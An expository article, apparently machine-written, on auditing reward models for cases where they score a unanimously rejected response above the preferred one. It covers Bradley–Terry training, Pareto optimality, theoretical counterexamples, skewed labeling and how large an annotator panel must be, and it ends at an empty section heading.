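# Auditing reward models against unanimous human preferences

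## What does it mean for a reward model to reverse a unanimous preference?

A reward model is an AI model that scores responses to prompts, and the scores are meant to predict how much people would prefer each response. Developers train reward models on human choices between pairs of responses, then train a chatbot to write responses that earn high scores. This lets the scores stand in for human judgment on far more text than people could read. People often disagree about which of two responses is better, in which case the scores can't match everyone's preference. But if everyone prefers the same response and the reward model gives the other one a higher score, it has reversed a unanimous preference.

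In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) published 64,832 human comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, usually known as the TL;DR comparisons. One post, for example, came from someone dating a married man. In summary A, the man is separated from his wife but still lives with her, and none of the writer's friends support the relationship. Summary B leaves out the separation, garbles the remark about friends and ends with "Help me please." In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) report that all 22 votes on this pair went to A. They compare it with a pair of summaries about a road trip across the US, on which the vote was 11 to 11.

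### From votes to scores to a trained model

The procedure that Stiennon and colleagues used has since become standard. They gathered summaries of each post from several models and from the post's own author, and paid people to pick the better of two. A prompt with two responses for people to compare is called a preference pair. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already summarize, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict people's choices. They then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to adjust a language model, called the policy, until the summaries it generated scored well with the reward model.

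What connects a score to a human choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which is still the basis of the most common training objective for reward models according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the margin, the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

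Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 gives a predicted preference of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, a margin of 3 gives about 95%, and a margin of −1 gives 27%. Adding a hundred points to both scores leaves the margin and the prediction unchanged, so a score of 4.2 is uninformative on its own.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing a loss, which for each vote is

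$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

On the married-man pair, each of the 22 votes adds 0.31 to the loss if the margin is 1 in A's favor and 1.31 if it is 1 in B's favor. Since nobody voted for B, a bigger margin for A always lowers the loss, and training on this pair alone would keep widening the margin indefinitely. On the road-trip pair, the votes are evenly split, so the loss is lowest at a margin of zero. Training on a unanimous pair alone therefore never teaches a model to reverse it. Reversals can still happen because one network scores every response to every prompt, and a change that fits one pair also moves the scores of others.

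Many developers discard the vote counts before training and keep only the majority's choice on each pair. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe this common practice in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A pair that people decided 22 to 0 then looks the same in the training data as one they decided 12 to 10.

Errors in the scores then pass into the policy, and training can amplify them. The usual training objective rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for the ideal solution, in which a score margin of only 0.5, with a penalty weight of 0.1, multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response against the other by about 148. If the reward model has reversed the preference, this increase goes to the response people rejected. When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies harder and harder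 against an early version of their reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the scores ran opposite to what people preferred.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. An auditor can still compute the policy's implicit reward from its probabilities relative to those of a reference model.

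Other developers use an LLM judge, an ordinary language model prompted to compare two responses or grade one, sometimes with a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of this approach. As *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, a reward model scores each response separately and the higher score wins, whereas a pairwise judge sees both at once. A judge's verdict can depend on the order of the responses. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its verdicts were consistent only 65% of the time. In an audit, an apparent reversal by a judge may therefore be due to the order in which the responses were presented.

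### The terms of an audit

A pair's panel is the group of people who judged it, and the annotator pool is the population from which the researchers hired them. For the TL;DR comparisons, the pool was mostly freelancers and staff of labeling companies. A response's vote share is the fraction of the panel that preferred it, which is 22 out of 22 for summary A.

Population agreement is the fraction of the whole pool that would prefer the response, which a panel can only estimate. If one member of the pool in twenty would have picked summary B, a panel of 22 drawn at random would still vote 22 to 0 about a third of the time. A near-unanimous preference is therefore defined as one whose population agreement, not the panel's vote, exceeds a stated threshold, such as 90% or 95%.

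Whether a preference is unanimous can depend on who is asked. *Whose Gold?* (2026) covers MultiPref, a set of 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. On 2,885 of the pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups still disagreed substantially. Although two votes per group is thin evidence of unanimity, anyone who reports a unanimous preference should say whose it is.

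A consensus set consists of preference pairs that the developers kept out of training and on which a panel agreed unanimously or nearly so. A reward model reverses one of these pairs when it scores the response that people rejected above the one they preferred, and its reversal rate is the share of consensus pairs that it reverses. Suppose the panel preferred summary A to summary B, but the model gives A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 1.2. The margin is −0.5, the predicted preference for A is 38%, and the model has reversed the pair. If it reverses 40 of 1,000 consensus pairs, its reversal rate is 4%.

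### What does not count as a reversal

No reversal is possible on the road-trip pair, because half the panel agrees with whichever summary gets the higher score. The same is true, though less obviously, of a pair that people decided three votes to two, because a model that ranks the minority's choice higher still agrees with two reasonable people out of five. Pairs like this are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved things like the length of a response, its complexity or a vague prompt. These are matters of taste or interpretation, so it would be odd to call either side wrong.

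A model can also pick the right winner with the wrong confidence. A margin of 0.1 in favor of summary A means a predicted preference of about 52%, far less than the 22–0 vote warrants, but the model still ranks A higher, so the pair is not a reversal. A margin of 3 on the road-trip pair is the opposite mistake, because the model predicts 95% agreement when the panel split evenly. Both are failures of calibration to agreement, the match between a predicted preference probability and the fraction of people who hold that preference. Zhang and colleagues measured something similar on MultiPref, where a large reward model from the developer Skywork gave its favored response an average predicted preference of 84% when annotators agreed and 76% when most of them had called the pair a tie. They computed these averages for whichever response the model scored higher. A reversed pair and a correctly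 ranked one can therefore yield the same number, so the averages measure the model's confidence but not its reversal rate.

Finally, reversing a preference can be confused with failing a test of correctness. For most prompts in *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), a reward model must pick the one good response out of four. For prompts with precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks which response complies. For mathematics, they confirmed the answers by hand. They chose this design partly because human preferences are subjective, and they treat agreement with preferences as a different thing to measure. A reward model that ranks a wrong proof above a right one has failed such a test, but whether it has reversed a preference depends on which proof people chose, and perhaps nobody asked them. A reversal is a disagreement with people, and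 the reward model may not be at fault. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If a whole panel did so, a reward model that scored the correct answer higher would reverse their preference and be right.

### Why benchmark accuracy cannot show reversals

Researchers usually report a reward model's accuracy against human choices, which is the share of preference pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the response that a person, or a majority, preferred. On a consensus set, accuracy and the reversal rate add up to 100%, leaving aside exact ties. On an ordinary benchmark, the reversal rate cannot be calculated from accuracy alone, because the benchmark mixes pairs on which everyone agrees with pairs on which people largely disagree.

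Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model agreed with labelers on summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. The model may have been about as good as a person, but a model can also reach human-level agreement while reversing many unanimous preferences. Consider an invented benchmark in which a quarter of the pairs are unanimous and the population splits 70 to 30 on all the rest. Two people drawn at random agree on 68.5% of the pairs. A reward model that never reverses a unanimous pair and matches the majority on 70% of the contested ones also agrees with a random person 68.5% of the time. So does a model that matches the majority on every contested pair but reverses 36% of the unanimous ones.

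Something similar has appeared in real data, though for images rather than text. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs, and trained small models to predict the majority's choice. One model scored each image separately, as a reward model does, and a second looked at both images together.

| Panel vote | Share of pairs | Accuracy, images scored separately | Accuracy, images compared jointly |
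|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 67.7% | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 36% | 56.4% | 60.0% |
| 3–2 | 47% | 55.8% | 60.2% |
| All pairs | 100% | 58.3% | 61.1% |

The second model is better overall but slightly worse on the unanimous pairs, where its reversal rate is 34.7%, against 32.3% for the first. The unanimous pairs are the smallest group, so the difference may well be noise, but the bottom row doesn't show it at all. Nor does that row show where the model falls short of people. A single designer matches the panel's majority on 74% of the pairs on average, 13 points more than the second model. The model is level with a single designer on the 3–2 pairs but 35 points behind on the unanimous pairs, where every designer matches the majority by definition.

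Breaking accuracy down by annotator agreement would solve the problem, but it requires several recorded votes on each pair. *Whose Gold?* notes that few datasets keep each annotator's label. The original release of HelpSteer2 gave only combined labels and left out the pairs with high disagreement, though Zhang and colleagues later published the individual annotations.

### Pareto optimality

A reward model that reverses a unanimous preference violates Pareto optimality, a rule from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. The rule requires that if every voter ranks A above B, the combined ranking does too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, treat the annotators as voters and reward-model training as the method that combines their rankings. They call Pareto optimality a basic requirement and point out that every standard voting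 method satisfies it. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, state it as a condition on scores, requiring $r(A) > r(B)$ for every pair on which all voters prefer A. Because the inequality is strict, a model that gave both summaries of the married-man post exactly the same score would violate Pareto optimality without reversing the preference.

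Many people regard this as a minimal requirement, partly because ranking summary A first overrules nobody. Any decision on the road-trip pair, by contrast, overrules half the panel, and people can disagree about which half to overrule. The requirement also holds under either interpretation of human disagreement. If annotators are noisy observers of some true quality, a vote of 22 to 0 is the clearest signal they can send. If they have different values, those values agree in this case. Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is rare in practice, but argue that a method that violates the requirement ignores "the strongest possible consensus signal".

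Pareto optimality can also always be satisfied, unlike majority rule. Majority preferences can form a cycle, with most voters preferring A to B, most preferring B to C, and most preferring C to A, so that no ranking agrees with all of them. Unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle if each voter has a consistent ranking, because any single voter's ranking agrees with all of them. Near-unanimous preferences almost never can, because if more than 90% of voters agree with each preference in a cycle, the cycle must include more than ten responses to the same prompt.

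An audit tests something slightly different from the axiom. Pareto optimality concerns votes that the combining method is given, and Ge and colleagues proved that ordinary reward-model training can violate it even on those votes. A consensus set contains pairs whose votes the model never saw, so a reversal there can also be a failure to generalize. If the set requires only 95% agreement, up to one person in twenty may agree with the reversal.

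## Why can training on human preferences reverse one that everybody shares?

Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference simply because one set of weights has to fit every pair. In their proof, the training data contain every voter's choice on every pair, nobody votes carelessly, and training finds the best possible fit. That fit still scores one response below another, even though every voter prefers the first.

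### Responses as points, voters as directions

The proof uses a simplified setting that Ge and colleagues call linear social choice. Each response is a point, described by a list of numbers called its features. In a real reward model, these would be the numbers that reach the final layer. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so with two features the score is

$$r(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$$

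We can draw the weights $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ as an arrow, and a response scores higher the further it lies in the arrow's direction. Each voter also ranks the responses by an arrow of their own. A voter with the arrow (1, 1) values both features equally, while a voter with the arrow (−1, 0) wants as little as possible of the first feature and doesn't care about the second. Training fits a single arrow for everybody, using the voters' rankings but not their arrows.

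Any single voter's arrow respects all the unanimous preferences, so there is always an arrow that does. Training can still reverse one of these preferences because another arrow has a lower loss. Linear rewards also can't produce every ranking. If b lies exactly halfway between a and c, its score is always the average of theirs, so b can never come first. This limit doesn't cause the reversal of unanimous preferences.

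The theorem applies to any loss function that is convex (each further step in the wrong direction raises the loss by at least as much as the last), never falls as the model's disagreement with a vote grows, and can drop below its value at a margin of zero. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions, as do two common alternatives, the hinge and exponential losses. For each such loss, the best fit violates Pareto optimality on some collection of responses and voters.

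### The counterexample

Ge and colleagues start with three responses, a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0), and two groups of voters. The larger group has the arrow (1, 1) and ranks them a, b, c. The smaller group has the arrow (−1, 0) and ranks them c, b, a, so the groups disagree about every pair.

They then add a near-copy of each response. The copies a′ and b′ sit a tiny distance ε to the left of the originals. The copy c′ sits at (−ε, δε), slightly to the left of c and slightly above it. The smaller group prefers c′ to c because c′ is further left. The larger group prefers it too, provided δ is greater than 1, because the gain on the second feature then outweighs the loss on the first. This is the only pair on which everyone agrees. (The published proof sets δ below 1, which would turn the larger group against c′. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains a wrong but correctable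 value, and for the Bradley–Terry loss a δ above 1 is enough.)

The table works this out for a larger group of 60%, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 2.

| Response | Features | Larger group's score | Smaller group's score | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.542 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.540 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.283 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.281 |
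| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Both groups score c′ above c, but the fitted reward scores it below. The fitted weights are about 0.26 and 0.02, and they are determined almost entirely by the 14 disputed pairs, each split 60 to 40. A 60–40 split alone would give a margin of 0.41, but the margin between a and c has to equal the margin between a and b plus the margin between b and c, so the three can't all be 0.41. The fitted margins are instead 0.26 between a and b, 0.28 between b and c, and 0.54 between a and c. Since a and b differ only in the first feature, their margin fixes the first weight at 0.26. Since b and c differ by one unit of each feature, their margin of 0.28 is the sum of the two weights, so the second weight is 0.02. With these weights, c′ loses 0.0026 relative to c on the first feature and gains only 0.0005 on the second.

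The second weight would have to be more than half the first to put c′ ahead of c, but raising it that far would reduce the loss on the unanimous pair very little. The pair adds 0.693 to the loss for each voter at a margin of zero, and 0.688 at a margin of 0.01 in favor of c′. Raising the second weight to 0.13 would bring c′ level with c, but it would also widen the margin between a and c, which is already too wide, from 0.54 to 0.65.

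*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. When voters dispute a pair, a wide margin in either direction contradicts some of them, so large weights increase the loss. Together, the disputed pairs act roughly like a cap on the length of the model's weight vector. Training then uses the available length where it reduces the loss most, which tends to be on comparisons that point in a common direction or whose two responses lie far apart. The comparison between c′ and c doesn't share a direction with the others, and its two responses are close together.

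An example with a single voter, where no disagreement is possible, shows that a cap on the length of the model's arrow is enough by itself to cause a reversal. Suppose the voter's arrow is (0.5, 1) and the responses are at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The voter ranks (1, 0) first, (−0.01, 0.01) second and (0, 0) last. If the model's arrow must have length 1, the best fit points almost exactly along (1, 0), because two of the three comparisons involve the response at (1, 0) and depend almost entirely on the first feature. That arrow scores (−0.01, 0.01) below (0, 0), which reverses the voter's preference between them.

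The reversals in these examples are very narrow. In the table, the model predicts a 49.9% preference for c′ over c. Moving c′ further from c gives their comparison more influence, and if the table's other numbers stay the same, the reversal disappears once ε passes roughly 0.04. At that point, c′ is still less than a tenth as far from c as b is from a. The example therefore concerns two responses that the features barely distinguish, though people may distinguish them easily. Two medical answers that differ only in one digit of a dose could have very similar features.

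The same mechanism can also reverse a near-unanimous preference. If a few voters preferred c to c′, the pull toward c′ would be even weaker, and a small enough group of them would hardly affect the rest of the fit.

### Majority votes and a different rule

Ge and colleagues test a second requirement, pairwise majority consistency. If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and a linear reward can produce it, the rule must return that ranking. In the table, the larger group is a majority, so the rule should return that group's ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit fails because it swaps c and c′.

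This requirement is more debatable than Pareto optimality because it can mean siding with 51% of voters on everything. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that with two groups of voters and comparisons in every direction, the result would have to jump from one group's arrow to the other's as the second group's share passed one half. A compromise between the two arrows might be better.

Ge and colleagues prove that training only on the majority's choice in each pair satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But they also prove that no linear rule that uses only these choices can guarantee Pareto optimality. A linear reward can't always match every majority, and these choices don't show which majorities are unanimous and which are narrow.

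They propose an alternative called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority vote. The rule first excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. At least one ranking always remains, because a voter's own ranking can't contradict a preference that every voter shares. The rule then considers the remaining rankings that a linear reward can produce. Of the responses that come first in at least one of these rankings, it puts the one with the highest Copeland score in first place. It fills second place the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continues down the list. The rule satisfies both requirements, and a computer can carry it out by solving a series of small linear programs, a standard kind of optimization problem.

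It also doesn't need anyone's complete ranking, only which option the majority prefers in each pair and a list of the unanimous preferences. Someone would still have to estimate that list from a limited number of votes. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing training methods.

### What more data does

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated the counterexample with the same settings as the table, but added random noise to the votes. The number of votes per pair ranged from 5 to 2,000, with 30 runs at each size. Bradley–Terry training violated Pareto optimality more often as the number of votes increased, and did so in every run with 2,000 votes per pair. Leximax Copeland never violated it, which was guaranteed because the rule enforces the unanimous preference directly.

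With only a few votes, noise in the weights sometimes ranks c′ correctly above c by chance. With more votes, the noise shrinks and the fit converges on the wrong order, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix this failure.

The simulation also shows that such a reversal can matter little. Both methods ranked a first, so their top-ranked responses were equally good for the worst-off group of voters. The reversed pair was at the bottom of the ranking, and a policy trained to produce high-scoring responses would seldom produce either one.

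### What larger models do

Training can still reverse a unanimous preference when the reward model is more flexible than a linear one. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the voters linear but let the reward be a polynomial in the features. They proved that for any fixed degree, there are responses on which the best fit violates Pareto optimality.

Hollender and Kraiczy's construction needs only three voters. Two want as much as possible of the first feature, and the third wants as much as possible of the second. On the disputed responses, every gain in the first feature comes with a larger loss in the second. A reward that penalizes both features equally, $-x_1 - x_2$, therefore ranks these responses as the majority does. Hollender and Kraiczy position the responses so that no other polynomial of the allowed degree fits as well. They then add a response with slightly more of both features than an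 existing one. All three voters prefer the new response, but the fitted reward scores it lower than the existing one.

In effect, the reward has learned a pattern that holds across the disputed pairs and applied it to a pair where it doesn't hold, much as a reward model might learn to favor long answers.

Greater flexibility makes the counterexample larger. The construction uses 4 responses for a polynomial of degree 1 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for ReLU neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width of at least two and limited weight sizes. For these networks, the number of responses grows with the cube of the width. At a width of 100, the construction uses about 1.5 million responses and votes on all of the roughly one trillion pairs among them. Much smaller counterexamples may exist, so using fewer responses doesn't rule out a reversal. But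 the theorem only rules out a guarantee against reversals for networks of a fixed size, and it leaves open whether larger networks make fewer reversals in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

The voters in their paper are principles rather than people, as in methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where written principles guide the comparisons. One principle might favor the more helpful response and another the less toxic one. A reversal then means that a response can score higher than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic. They think Pareto optimality is more relevant with a few principles than with many human raters, because unanimous agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as raters are added. For human panels, the near-unanimous version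 of the problem is more realistic.

### Which comparisons restore unanimity

Hollender and Kraiczy also found conditions under which ordinary training of a linear reward does satisfy Pareto optimality. Their theorem assumes that the comparisons point in all directions equally often, that the two responses in each pair are the same distance apart, and that at least two voters have different arrows.

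With such evenly spread comparisons, and for an arrow of a given length, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between the model's arrow and the voter's own. If the model's arrow reverses a unanimous preference, turning it toward the direction that everyone prefers reduces its angle to every voter's arrow, so every voter's loss falls. An arrow that reverses a unanimous preference therefore can't be the best fit. This guarantee also covers pairs that nobody compared, which makes it stronger than the original axiom.

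Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which Pareto optimality fails even though the directions are uniform, because the distances vary with direction. The guarantee holds if the distances are identical, and also if they vary within some limit but follow the same distribution in every direction and for every voter. Developers could equalize the distances by rescaling each pair's difference before computing the loss. Evening out the directions is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. A language model typically has thousands of features, so covering every direction evenly looks unrealistic, though a developer could look for the worst gaps. Even when the directions and distances both meet these conditions, pairwise majority consistency can fail.

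### Uneven labeling

Suppose instead that the model could give each response any score, independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to it, so A does at least as well as B against every other response and beats B directly. A therefore has a higher Borda score than B, and the ranking preserves the unanimous preference.

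This result assumes that the training data include the whole population's preferences on every pair. Real datasets contain votes on only a small share of pairs, and different people often vote on different pairs. Training on such data can reverse a unanimous preference even when the scores are unrestricted.

In an invented example, half of a population ranks three responses c, a, b, from best to worst, and the other half ranks them a, b, c. Everyone prefers a to b, and c ties with each of them. A developer collects 100 comparisons of a with c and 100 of b with c. By accident, 80 of the comparisons of a with c come from people who rank c first, and 80 of the comparisons of b with c come from people who rank c last. So a beats c only 20% of the time, while b beats c 80% of the time, although every vote is honest. This could happen if, for example, b came from a newer model and a different contractor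 labeled its comparisons.

With c's score fixed at 0, Bradley–Terry training scores a at ln(20/80) = −1.39 and b at ln(80/20) = 1.39. The model predicts that 94% of people prefer b to a, but nobody does.

Now add $n$ direct comparisons of a with b, all of which a wins. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, a property that Halpern and colleagues use in their proof. For a and b this means

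$$100\,\sigma(r_a) + n\,\sigma(r_a - r_b) = 20 + n$$

$$100\,\sigma(r_b) + n\,\sigma(r_b - r_a) = 80$$

Subtracting the equation for a from the equation for b gives

$$100\,[\sigma(r_b) - \sigma(r_a)] + n\,[\sigma(r_b - r_a) - \sigma(r_a - r_b)] = 60 - n$$

The left side is positive if b has the higher score, negative if a does, and zero if they tie. So b stays ahead until the developer adds more than 60 direct comparisons.

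| Direct comparisons, all won by a | Margin of a over b | Predicted preference for a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.77 | 6% |
| 20 | −1.20 | 23% |
| 40 | −0.45 | 39% |
| 60 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.54 | 63% |

Even 100 direct, unanimous votes bring the prediction to only 63%. If the people comparing a and b with c had been a representative mix, the same 100 votes would have brought it to 82%.

### Bad luck or a built-in reversal

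Ordinary estimation error can also reverse the order of a and b, without the structural cause described above. Suppose the developer assigns people to pairs at random, so that a and b should each win about 50 of their 100 comparisons with c, and collects only 5 direct comparisons of a with b. By the equations above, b gets the higher score if it happens to beat c at least 6 more times than a does. The chance of this is about 22%.

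With ten times as much data of every kind, the chance falls to about 1%, and with a hundred times as much, it is practically zero. Under the uneven assignment, b comes out ahead at all three sizes because its surplus of wins over c grows as fast as the number of direct comparisons.

This suggests a rough test, which is to retrain the reward model on fresh samples of the same kind of data. Reversals caused by bad luck should appear in some retrained models but not others, and should become rarer as the samples grow. Structural reversals should persist. However, the test can't identify the structural cause. Reversals would persist whether they came from spending the budget on disputed pairs or from a skewed assignment of annotators, but the two causes need different remedies. Direct votes on the affected pairs would correct the skewed assignment, but in Rawat's simulation, 2,000 direct votes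 on the unanimous pair were not enough to correct for a budget spent on disputed pairs.

### Choosing from a list

The way a developer asks for preferences can also reverse them. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, trained a reward model on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. It picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases.

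When each training example offered one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model scored the preferred answer higher in about 70% of test pairs. With three GPT-4 answers per example instead of one, accuracy on the same pairs fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

The cause is the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists, in which the chance of choosing a response is proportional to $e^{r}$. This extension assumes that a new option takes votes from the others in proportion to their existing shares, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (the IIA of the title). But people who want an informative answer divide their votes among three nearly identical ones. Each GPT-4 answer gets about 23% of the votes, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30% and therefore a higher score.

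This experiment reversed a 70% majority, but larger majorities are harder to reverse. With three near-copies of the popular answer in each list, vote-splitting can overturn any majority below 75%. Overturning a 90% preference would take at least ten near-copies, and a 95% preference at least twenty. Vote-splitting can't overturn a unanimous preference, because the other answer gets no votes. Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a list into several pairwise choices, which may be more robust but could have flaws of its own. Reward models trained on ordinary pairs don't have this problem.

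### How far the theorems reach

The impossibility results above all concern worst cases. Ge and colleagues, and later Hollender and Kraiczy, show that bad collections of responses and voters exist by carefully choosing the positions of the responses. Their proofs don't estimate how common such collections are among real prompts and annotators.

The theorems also assume fixed features, whereas developers often train the whole network, including the features. Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case for this reason. In the counterexample, a network that could change its features might move c′ away from c, which would allow it to fit the unanimous preference. But training wouldn't particularly favor this change, because the unanimous pair contributes so little to the loss.

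More detailed features can also increase a reward model's avoidable loss. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits this loss into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to tell responses apart, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The other comes from disagreements that no set of scores can match, such as majority cycles, and more detailed features expose more of these. On three real datasets of human preferences, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A developer who chose features to minimize this total might therefore end up with ones that can't separate c′ from c. If the features were identical for the two responses, the result would be a tie rather than a reversal.

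Modern reward models may be too large for the budget to bind. A network with billions of weights, trained on tens of thousands of pairs, could probably fit almost any set of votes on those pairs, including every unanimous one. However, developers commonly stop training early or penalize large weights so that the network doesn't memorize the votes. Either practice limits the margins roughly as a cap on the arrow's length does, and in Hollender and Kraiczy's single-voter example a cap alone was enough to cause a reversal. If this mechanism operates in real reward models, its reversals should have small margins and be concentrated on pairs whose responses have very similar features.

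## How many annotators must agree before a preference counts as near-unanimous?

A unanimous panel is weaker evidence of population agreement than it looks. Even after the 22–0 vote on the married-man post, one in eight members of the annotator pool might prefer summary B.

### What a unanimous vote rules out

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the pool prefers A, and that the $n$ members of the panel are a random sample who vote independently. They all choose A with probability $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

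$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If all three annotators prefer A, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of people who prefer A is 37%, so a 3–0 vote doesn't rule out that most people prefer B. With five unanimous votes, the bound is 55%. Establishing 90% agreement at the same confidence level takes 29 unanimous votes, the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^n$ is below 0.05. Establishing 95% agreement takes 59, and 99% takes 299.

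The 5% is the chance that a pair with exactly 90% agreement gets a 29–0 vote. The share of 29–0 pairs whose agreement is below 90% is a different number, and it depends on how many contested pairs there were to begin with.

A Bayesian calculation includes this information as a prior, an assumption made before anyone votes about how common each level of agreement is. With a uniform prior, which treats every level as equally common, the probability that agreement exceeds a threshold $t$ after $n$ unanimous votes is $1 - t^{n+1}$. The lower bound becomes $0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, as if one more person had voted for A. But this prior is optimistic, because it implies that a fifth of all pairs have at least 90% agreement in one direction or the other. The last column of the table uses a more sceptical prior, proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$, which implies that fewer than 2% of pairs have that much agreement.

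| Unanimous votes | 95% lower bound on agreement | Probability that agreement exceeds 90%, uniform prior | Same probability, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 34% | 4% |
| 5 | 55% | 47% | 7% |
| 10 | 74% | 69% | 18% |
| 22 | 87% | 91% | 52% |
| 29 | 90% | 96% | 67% |
| 59 | 95% | 99.8% | 96% |

Auditors could estimate the prior from their own data, but small panels limit the accuracy of the estimate. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) studies the equivalent problem of estimating how the biases of many coins are distributed from a few tosses of each. When the number of tosses per coin is small, the error is inversely proportional to that number, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Auditors therefore can't make up for having few votes per pair by collecting more pairs.

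With three votes per pair, the share of unanimous panels can't establish whether a dataset contains near-unanimous preferences. If half the pairs split the population 95 to 5 and the other half split it evenly, about 55% of panels will be unanimous. The share is about the same if every pair splits the population 82 to 18, although that dataset contains no near-unanimous preferences. With five votes per pair, the shares are 42% and 37%, so a large enough sample can distinguish the two datasets.

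### Coin flips among the unanimous pairs

Contested pairs that get a unanimous vote by chance can make a good reward model look bad. In a dataset where preferences split 95:5 on half the pairs and 50:50 on the other half, three annotators will agree unanimously on 86% of the 95:5 pairs and 25% of the 50:50 pairs. If only the unanimous pairs are kept, the 50:50 pairs make up 23% of the consensus set.

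An ideal model would always give the higher score to the response that most people prefer. When people are evenly split, there is no such response, so the model would match the panel only half the time. It would therefore appear to reverse about 11% of the consensus set without making any mistakes.

| Panel size | 95:5 pairs that pass | Coin flips that pass | Coin flips in the consensus set | Apparent reversal rate of an ideal model |
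|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 25% | 23% | 11% |
| 5 | 77% | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

These figures depend on the mix of pairs. If 90% of the original pairs were coin flips, the ideal model would appear to reverse 36% of the consensus set with three annotators, 21% with five and 1.4% with ten. Contested pairs are common in real data. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting those where every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference.

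Enlarging the panel quickly filters out pairs on which people are evenly split, but it is slower to filter out pairs on which a sizeable minority disagrees. A pair that splits the population 80 to 20 still gets a 10–0 vote about 11% of the time. The ideal model isn't penalized on such a pair because it ranks the pair as the panel does. A real model that ranks the pair the other way would be counted as reversing a consensus, even though one person in five shares its ranking.

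### Unanimous in one pool, opposed in another

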